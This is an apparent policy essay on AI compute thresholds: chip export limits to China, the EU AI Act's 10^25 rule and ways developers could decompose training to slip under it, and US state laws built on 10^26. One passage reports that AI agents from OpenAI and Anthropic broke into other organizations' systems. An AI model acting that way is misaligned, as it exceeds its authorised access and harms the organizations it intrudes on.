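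Critics reply that the policy's stated purpose in 2022 was to restrict China's access to advanced computing, and that Nvidia sold China nearly the same computing under another name. The critics are right about the A800 and H800, since the government reached the same conclusion within a year. The H20 is a closer case. It made training large models in China more expensive, which was the aim of the 2023 limits, but did little to restrict running them.

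The argument for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American ones looks weaker now that Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back the H200. Supporters of sales can answer that Chinese companies had learned from two years of changing limits not to rely on Nvidia. That may be true, but it is an argument against restricting chips at all, and it does not show that selling a chip just under the limit serves a policy of restriction.

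## The European Union's 10^25 training threshold

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a model once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, whatever chips the developer used, whereas American export rules limit the chips a developer can buy. The Act's rule applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The threshold is a good test of decomposition because it applies to total training compute, and a developer may be able to move some of that compute to another model, to another company, or to the time after training ends.

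### A presumption that developers can rebut

Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it using other criteria. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the article presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the threshold is only evidence of capability, so the developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. By contrast, the owner of a rifle with a 15.9-inch barrel cannot escape the 1934 act by proving that the gun is harmless.

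Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can attach test results or other arguments against the classification to the notification, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

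The Commission does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level. As the best models improve, a developer whose model is slightly above 10^25 should find the presumption easier to rebut. A model below the threshold that matches the best ones also legally belongs to the class, but its developer has no duty to notify anyone. In practice the Commission would have to notice the model and act, and when it published the guidelines it had not yet specified which tests would prove such capabilities. Staying under 10^25 may therefore have much the same effect as falling outside the definition.

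### Which compute counts

Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy. The draft guidelines had used 10^22, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it thought did not represent what the Act should cover.

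A model's abilities override this number in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the number is general-purpose if it has a wide range of abilities. The developer of a very large specialized model can therefore argue, like the owner of a braced pistol, that the rule does not cover the product.

The guidelines offer two ways to calculate the total. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For many language models it can instead use a formula:

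- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. By the hardware method, roughly 2,300 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed reach 10^25 in 100 days. Spreading the chips over many sites does not change the total.

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with these exceptions:

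| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Safety evaluations and other tests |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training of existing weights that the developer builds into the new model | Training of a teacher model used in distillation |
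| | Training of reward models, which grade another model's answers while it trains |

A developer's estimate of training compute is acceptable if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. That allowance is sensible for a figure calculated before training begins, but it can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side. A model that its developer honestly reports at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations might have taken 1.17 × 10^25.

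The guidelines show developers how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### The same model with one owner or two

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later gives it another 2 × 10^24 of training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. The further training counts whether it came before or after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of its main run as work on a single model. Work by a contractor for the developer also counts. Developers therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages, the simplest form of decomposition.

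The developer might instead release the model, and an unconnected company might then add the same 2 × 10^24. The Act puts its duties on a model's "provider". Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. Here it takes 22 percent, so the second company is not a provider, and the first is still the provider of a 9 × 10^24 model. A model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 is then on the market, and nobody has to notify the Commission.

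The first company did 82 percent of the work and left the rest to a second company, much like the maker of an "80 percent" gun receiver. In 2022 the ATF responded to such receivers by considering how easily a buyer could finish them. The Commission asks only how much work the second company did, so it has no direct way to hold the first responsible for selling something nearly complete.

The gap is narrow for a single modification. It exists only if the original model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations, because adding a third to anything smaller gives a total below 10^25. The total also can't go much above 1.3 × 10^25 before the second company becomes a provider. That company would then have to count the original training as well as its own, so it would probably face the systemic-risk duties. But the guidelines do not address a chain of companies. If the Commission measured each modification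 against the model that the company received, three companies that each added just under a third could take a 9 × 10^24 model to 2.1 × 10^25 without any of them becoming a provider.

The result also depends on what the first company discloses. If the second company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold. For an original model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and a modification of 2 × 10^24 is about sixty times that. The second company would then be a provider of a model whose total training compute it could not calculate.

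The Commission had a good reason to set a high threshold for modifications. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, and very few of the people who made them could have met a provider's duties. The Commission conceded that few modifications would meet the one-third test for now.

### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

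The Hugging Face count comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), in which Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower cutoff for fine-tuning. They start from the finding that a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. To cut the error by 2 percent, the smallest change they consider statistically reliable, a developer needs 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. They round this up and suggest that fine-tuning should count toward a threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one step or several.

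The proposal was written for Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. If the EU applied the same figure to companies that modify other people's models, the 22 percent modification in the example would count.

Both the 15 percent and the one-third figures assume that an operation used in fine-tuning improves a model about as much as one used in the main run. That assumption has become less reliable with reasoning training, in which a model practices solving problems step by step and is rewarded for correct answers. In an article written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was apparently built from. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, but o1 probably took less than 10 percent more compute than GPT-4o, which would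 be well below both figures. It scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, against 50 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered.

When a developer does the reasoning training itself, the Commission counts all of that compute toward the threshold. It does not count the compute used to train the reward model, although the quality of the rewards largely determines how much the main model learns.

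The Commission counts the compute used for anything that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes exempting work that only reduces risks to society, so that a developer near a threshold has no reason to do less of it. The paper would require an itemized report that an outsider can audit, since companies would be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

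### Distillation

The Commission's exemption for teacher models leaves the widest gap in its counting rules. A "student" model trained on a teacher's outputs needs less compute than a model trained on ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a comparison in which the best students matched conventionally trained models with 60 percent less compute. Epoch AI gives an older, more extreme case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The models in both cases were tiny by current standards.

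Suppose a company trains a student model with 5 × 10^24 operations and uses another 10^24 to generate private training data from its own teacher model, which took 2 × 10^26 to train.

| Rule | Total for the student | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's guidelines | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues: add the teacher's training | 2.06 × 10^26 | Yes, by about 20 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: cover any student whose teacher is over 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | Covered because of the teacher |
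| Pistillo and Villalobos: lower the threshold for students to 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Yes, by 6 times |

If the company published the data that the teacher generated, the Commission's total would fall to 5 × 10^24.

Adding all of the teacher's compute exaggerates the student's ability. A student small enough to run on a phone would be more than 20 times over the threshold if it had learned from this teacher. The case for lowering the threshold tenfold is weaker than it appears, because Pistillo and Villalobos derive the tenfold figure partly from students about ten times smaller than their teachers, and smaller students are usually weaker. The 60 percent saving would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24, not 10^24.

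Covering any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold looks like the best of these options, at least when the same company trained both. The company knows the teacher's compute, and it could still use the Act's rebuttal procedure to show that a student small enough to run on a phone is less capable than the best models.

The Commission may already have some power to do this. It says it interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It might argue that a student model is a continuation of its developer's earlier model. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the express exemption for the teacher's compute, and it works poorly for a student that had a large training run of its own.

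Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could keep an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold and release only its students. The guidelines do treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product the company sells. The Commission could argue that this covers a teacher, and the company could answer that the finished product runs without the teacher.

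### The American accusation against Chinese companies

A company can also distill someone else's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

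Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is common. Meta, for example, distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones. The dispute is over permission and over how much Chinese developers gained. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second account is easier to believe, since DeepSeek and others have also published efficient training methods that American researchers take seriously.

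Counting a teacher model's compute would be much harder if the teacher belonged to a competitor. The student's developer would not know the figure, and the competitor would have an interest in the answer. A rule covering any student of a large teacher would not require an exact figure, but the Commission would still have to prove where the student's training data came from.

### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to write training text for other models, without trying to copy the model that writes it. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples of private data and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

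The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer who collects text from the internet often cannot tell which of it a machine wrote. But the exemption also covers data that the developer itself generated and published, so a company could post its synthetic data online and train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues would exempt only data that a developer gets free from others, and would count any data that the same developer had released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began. Companies may seldom use this loophole, because their competitors could download the data too.

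A developer can also replace compute with human labor by paying experts to write examples instead of generating them. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger duties. The final version of SB 1047 applied only to models that exceeded both, so a developer could have avoided it by staying below either one.

### Model expansion

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The expanded model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The Commission counts the compute used both before and after the expansion, so a developer cannot leave part of the total uncounted by growing a model in steps. Pistillo and Villalobos had predicted this reading before the guidelines appeared.

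The Commission does not account for the compute that expansion saves. Studies collected by Pistillo and Villalobos found that expansion reached the same performance with 20 to 76 percent less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

This proposal is less convincing than the one on distillation. The studies used models such as BERT and GPT-2, which took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train, and the savings may not hold at a much larger scale. Expansion is also an ordinary efficiency gain, since the small model need not have any capabilities derived from a frontier model. Developers constantly find such gains, and a regulator that set a separate threshold for each would soon have a features test for training methods, which would give developers the same incentive to rename them. The Act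 already lets the Commission change the general threshold when algorithms improve, and that seems a better way to account for expansion.

### Heavier inference

A developer can also use compute after training, each time the model answers. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best one. The Act does not count this compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary approach all fail to address inference.

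Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, though mathematics and coding continue to improve. They propose converting the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and adding that to the training total. By their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per answer. If its developer ran it at 10^14, the rule would treat it as a 10^26 model.

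The conversion rests on a few experiments, mostly in mathematics and coding, and would be difficult to administer. The amount of inference can change with every request, and users of an open-weight model choose it themselves, so the developer may never know how much they use. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that heavy inference may be too expensive to use as a way around the law. If an answer normally costs a tenth of a cent, using 1,000 times the compute raises the cost to a dollar, which few companies could afford for millions of customers. That expense gives some protection against evasion by companies but very little against misuse, because a person who wants help with one dangerous project will gladly pay a dollar an answer.

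Epoch AI points out that tools such as a web browser or a coding environment can also greatly improve what a model achieves without adding any training compute. A rule about inference would miss that improvement too. For both inference and tools, testing the model under the conditions in which people will use it is probably more useful than converting everything into operations.

### Does cutting compute also cut danger?

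Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold gets a weaker model, and figures from Pistillo and Villalobos allow a rough check. Suppose a developer planned a run of 2 × 10^25 operations and cuts it to 9 × 10^24 to stay below the threshold. If nothing else changes, the relation between compute and error implies that the model's prediction errors will be about 13 percent larger. That is more than six times the smallest difference they consider reliable, so the law would have led to a weaker model.

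If the developer also uses distillation and saves 60 percent of the compute, as the best students did in the comparison above, a run of 9 × 10^24 is equivalent to an ordinary run of 2.25 × 10^25, which makes up the whole loss. This figure is calculated from small experiments, and no one has measured the saving near the threshold. But developers now routinely use distillation for commercial reasons, so the second case is more realistic.

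The best remaining argument for the threshold is that distillation needs a teacher model, which a developer first has to train at the frontier. If that developer sells the model in the EU, it has to assess the risks. A student model rarely surpasses its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads abilities that regulators already know about. Epoch AI, which is critical of the current counting rules, also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute.

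That argument supports the threshold as a way to spot new dangers, but much less as a way to limit the spread of old ones. A student model may have most of its teacher's ability to find security flaws without the teacher's training to refuse harmful requests, and Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties, doesn't require anyone to test it. Cutting compute reduces danger when a developer changes nothing else, but does so little or not at all when a strong teacher is available.

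### Amendments and enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI. The amendment did not withdraw any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act. Article 51 had applied since August 2025, and Ansari's September 2026 paper still gives 10^25 as the threshold in force. One change is relevant to decomposition. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, is now solely responsible for overseeing an AI system when the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

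Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grandfathering is much weaker than that of the 1994 assault weapons ban because it expires.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Bot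 Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

There appears to have been no public dispute about a compute total so far, and one may be slow to arise because the Commission depends on developers to report their own figures. No government has an independent technical means of checking them (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In November, three civil society groups asked EU leaders in an open letter to build such a means (summarized in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

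The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The easiest check for a team of that size would be to review cloud companies' billing records. Those records would not help with a developer that trains on its own chips or divides its work among several cloud companies.

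## The 10^26 threshold in American law as training gets cheaper

The American compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and has not changed since President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023. Since then, companies have put far more compute into their largest models, and better methods have let them reach a given ability with less. The threshold may therefore come to cover too many models while missing others that are just as capable but were trained with less compute.

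The 16-inch barrel limit in gun law still works because a short rifle is about as easy to hide as it was in 1960, but inflation has eroded the $200 tax. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as the tax did, but much faster, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

### From the executive order to the states

No publicly known model had crossed 10^26 when the order appeared. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates the largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. The drafters were aiming at the next generation of models. They made 10^26 a provisional figure, to apply until the Commerce Secretary defined which models companies had to report, and told the Secretary to update that definition regularly. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the figure was 10^23. President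 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had set a different number.

The state laws that passed copied the number but gave no agency the power to update it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order's figure remains the reference point for most state bills. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the compute figure every year, starting by 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that the threshold could not be updated to include measures other than compute. They expected the bill to become obsolete, covering routine models while missing small, efficient ones with dangerous abilities. Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but gave no agency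 the power to change it.

The table compares the order with California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The information on SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the information on the RAISE Act comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
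|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 to January 2025 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026, in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, if trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks | Same as California |
| Later modification | Not specified | Counts the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Same as California |
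| Revenue floor | None | Over $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Review of the number | Regular updates by the Commerce Secretary | Yearly recommendations to the legislature, first due by January 1, 2027 | Any recommended updates go in yearly reports from 2028 |

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, so a developer in either state must count that stage toward the total. Neither law mentions synthetic data or the teacher model in distillation, which the European Commission's guidelines cover in detail. It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must add the original developer's compute. Both laws define a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used", which suggests that only the company's own compute counts.

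Any developer that releases a model above 10^26 must publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a large company can't avoid these additional duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

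New York's RAISE Act originally measured a company's size by its spending. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier version also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS traces that clause to alarm over R1, a cheap and capable model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature replaced its definitions with California's, which measure size by revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the revenue test, a startup that has raised billions from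 investors but sells very little could train one of the largest models in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law uses the same compute and revenue figures, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, but they may be harder to keep current, since a state that changed its compute threshold on its own would break the match.

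### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that goal. The order also created a litigation task force and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California acts as possible prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override these laws.

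Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would apply to state laws on AI development, which presumably include all three of these. A Senate draft would also override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

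Neither draft has become law, so SB 53 remains in force and the New York and Illinois acts should take effect on schedule. A federal definition could change California's law even without overriding it, because the state's yearly review must align its recommendations with federal law where that fits the act's purposes.

### Bigger budgets and better methods

According to Kumar and Manning, the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a fixed ability has been falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months for language models, or fell nearly threefold a year. That estimate is old for this field, and it is based on how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular dangerous ability could be quite different.

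Suppose that the largest training run is exactly at the threshold when a legislature adopts it, and that the two trends continue at fourfold and threefold a year.

| Years later | Largest training run | Compute needed for the ability that first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, a developer could reach the ability that worried the legislature with 1/27 of the threshold compute, which would also be below the EU's threshold. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the run would cost about $2.6 million even if chips had not become cheaper. The result depends heavily on how quickly the compute needed falls. Epoch AI's estimates of the halving time range from 5 to 14 months, which would put the compute needed after three years between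 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

By the third year in the same table, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would be far behind the frontier, because the largest run is 64 times bigger. It would still be much more capable than anything the legislature had in mind, because three years of better methods would let it match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 operations at the start.

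Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability gets cheaper. If the purpose is to notice new dangers when they first appear, it should rise as the largest models use more compute. Heim and Koessler accept reasons for moving it either way. They would raise it if models above it turned out to be harmless, or if cheaper compute brought in many small developers. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself, neither of which has much to do with compute.

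California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes that keep the act's definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which would normally mean raising the threshold. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left them to future legislation.

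### How many models are above the line

In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still placed 10^25 at the frontier and 10^26 above it. A month later, Kumar and Manning reported that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 and about 30 had passed 10^25. They forecast that by the end of 2028, 81 models will have passed 10^26 (90 percent range 45 to 148) and 165 will have passed 10^25 (103 to 306).

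Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with the total compute used for AI. Past data suggested that this total grows 6.3-fold a year, and another analysis suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that companies would use 30 to 40 percent of the total to train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

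In those years, each tenfold band of model sizes received about ten times as much total compute as the band below it, so each band held roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, more bands lie above any fixed threshold, and each year's releases include more covered models than the previous year's. The forecast includes Chinese models that their makers may never offer in the United States, but it leaves out many lesser-known models because the data cover only notable ones.

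Epoch AI projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold. So far the public count is well below the 2026 projection. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

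That total of about 18 models above 10^25 is lower than the 30 counted a year earlier. Since the number of models that have ever crossed a threshold cannot fall, the two counts must rest on different lists or revised estimates. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI looks for large models by checking which developers own enough chips and which models match the test scores of others known to be above the threshold. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher than three, and the developers know it better than anyone in government.

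### Keeping the definition current

The most obvious remedy is to let an agency change the number. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI, 2025) calls updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It explains that legislators resist updating because sudden changes upset companies' plans, an agency might stretch the law to cover ordinary chatbots, and a state agency may lack the expertise. It recommends setting review dates in advance, naming a competent agency, and writing a purpose clause that limits any update to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field.

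California followed part of this advice. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered and whether outsiders can verify this. But the department can only recommend changes. CSIS describes a clause, dropped before the bill passed, that would have had the attorney general report on risky smaller developers, but the state would still have needed a new law to cover them. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules and could clarify which compute counts. But the legislature wrote 10^26 into the statute, so a rule that changed the number would probably fail in court, as the ATF's bump stock rule did.

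The history of gun laws supports giving an agency the power to update the threshold. The ATF tightened its import test in five months, whereas Congress never amended the 1994 ban, and California's legislature took ten years to deal with the bullet button. A yearly report to legislators is more than any of those gun laws had. But an agency can also weaken a rule quickly, as Commerce did when it raised the limits on chips for China.

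A relative threshold would update automatically. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used. An agency could publish a figure each year, but it would need reliable reports from every large developer, including foreign ones. A single very large run could also release every other company from its duties at once. And because a relative threshold only rises, it would let more models with older dangerous abilities escape coverage than a fixed one would.

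A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. The 1994 assault weapons ban had one, and Congress let the ban lapse instead of repairing it. A safer clause would make only the compute threshold expire, and a lower default would replace it if legislators did nothing. The three-year limit in the House draft instead applies to the override of state law. During those three years, at the rates assumed above, the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall 27-fold while states could not enforce or revise their definitions.

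Legislators could also regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, points out that American banking law imposes stricter rules on banks with more capital, and that banks generally still want to grow. But AI companies already want to use less compute. Regulating companies would also cover a large developer's distilled and expanded models without rules for counting their compute. Weil and colleagues prefer a compute threshold because compute tracks a model's risk more closely than its developer's size does.

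The revenue floor in the state laws only reduces duties for developers already above 10^26, so it is not a company test of this kind. A company with billions in revenue has no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A Michigan bill, still at an early stage, comes closer. CSIS reports that it would cover developers that spent over $100 million on compute in the past year and over $5 million on a single model. That would include many distilled models from large companies, but it would still miss a small company that copied a strong model cheaply. The dollar limits would also correspond to more compute each year as compute gets cheaper.

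### Who has been right about thresholds

Ball argued in spring 2024 that compute thresholds would soon become unworkable. If governments kept the threshold at about 10^26, he wrote, much of the industry would come under federal oversight. If they raised it to keep pace with the frontier, they would regulate only the largest firms, while smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities with less compute.

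His prediction about smaller developers has held up well. He cited a Cohere model that a year later outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of its parameters, and DeepSeek's R1 soon became a more famous example. His prediction about the industry has not come true yet. Even if the public count of three is much too low, few companies can afford a run above 10^26, and the revenue floors exempt small companies from the heavier duties. He could still be right if Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 is correct.

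Ball also thought that a rule for only the largest firms would add little, because they already took safety seriously. But the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS, later found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

Heim and Koessler, Weil and colleagues, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in an AI policy newsletter, all defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, a smaller role than Ball's criticism implies. The article argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities instead would mean thousands of evaluations that only big companies could afford. State legislators have mostly agreed, and their laws require reports and risk frameworks from the few developers above the threshold.

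Transformer also answered the objection that reasoning models gain ability after the main training run, by proposing to count reinforcement learning too. California and New York do so, although Heim and Koessler had advised against it as impractical. Transformer's other condition, that the threshold slowly rise, remains unmet. Weil and colleagues had warned that California's legislation would probably leave out updating unless somebody championed it, and the state's law provides only for a review that cannot change the number. The defenders' argument is sound for a threshold that somebody keeps up to date, but no American official now has the power to do that. Ball's criticism therefore applies better to the laws as written than to the idea of a compute threshold.

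The defenders' central prediction was that new dangers would appear first in the models trained with the most compute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. Mythos came from one of the best-funded developers, as Transformer's argument implied. But a month later it was not among the three models publicly listed as above 10^26, so nobody outside the company could say whether the threshold would have covered it.

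## Rules that name a capability or a model

A law can also try to define models like Anthropic's Mythos without counting compute. It can rely on an official's judgment based on several criteria, tests of what a model can do, a list of named models, or a description of the harm a model might cause. These definitions are more closely tied to the danger than a compute threshold is, but most are harder to apply before a model exists.

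### The Commission's power to designate a model

The AI Act lets the European Commission put a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of ability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. Only the criterion on reach contains a figure. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

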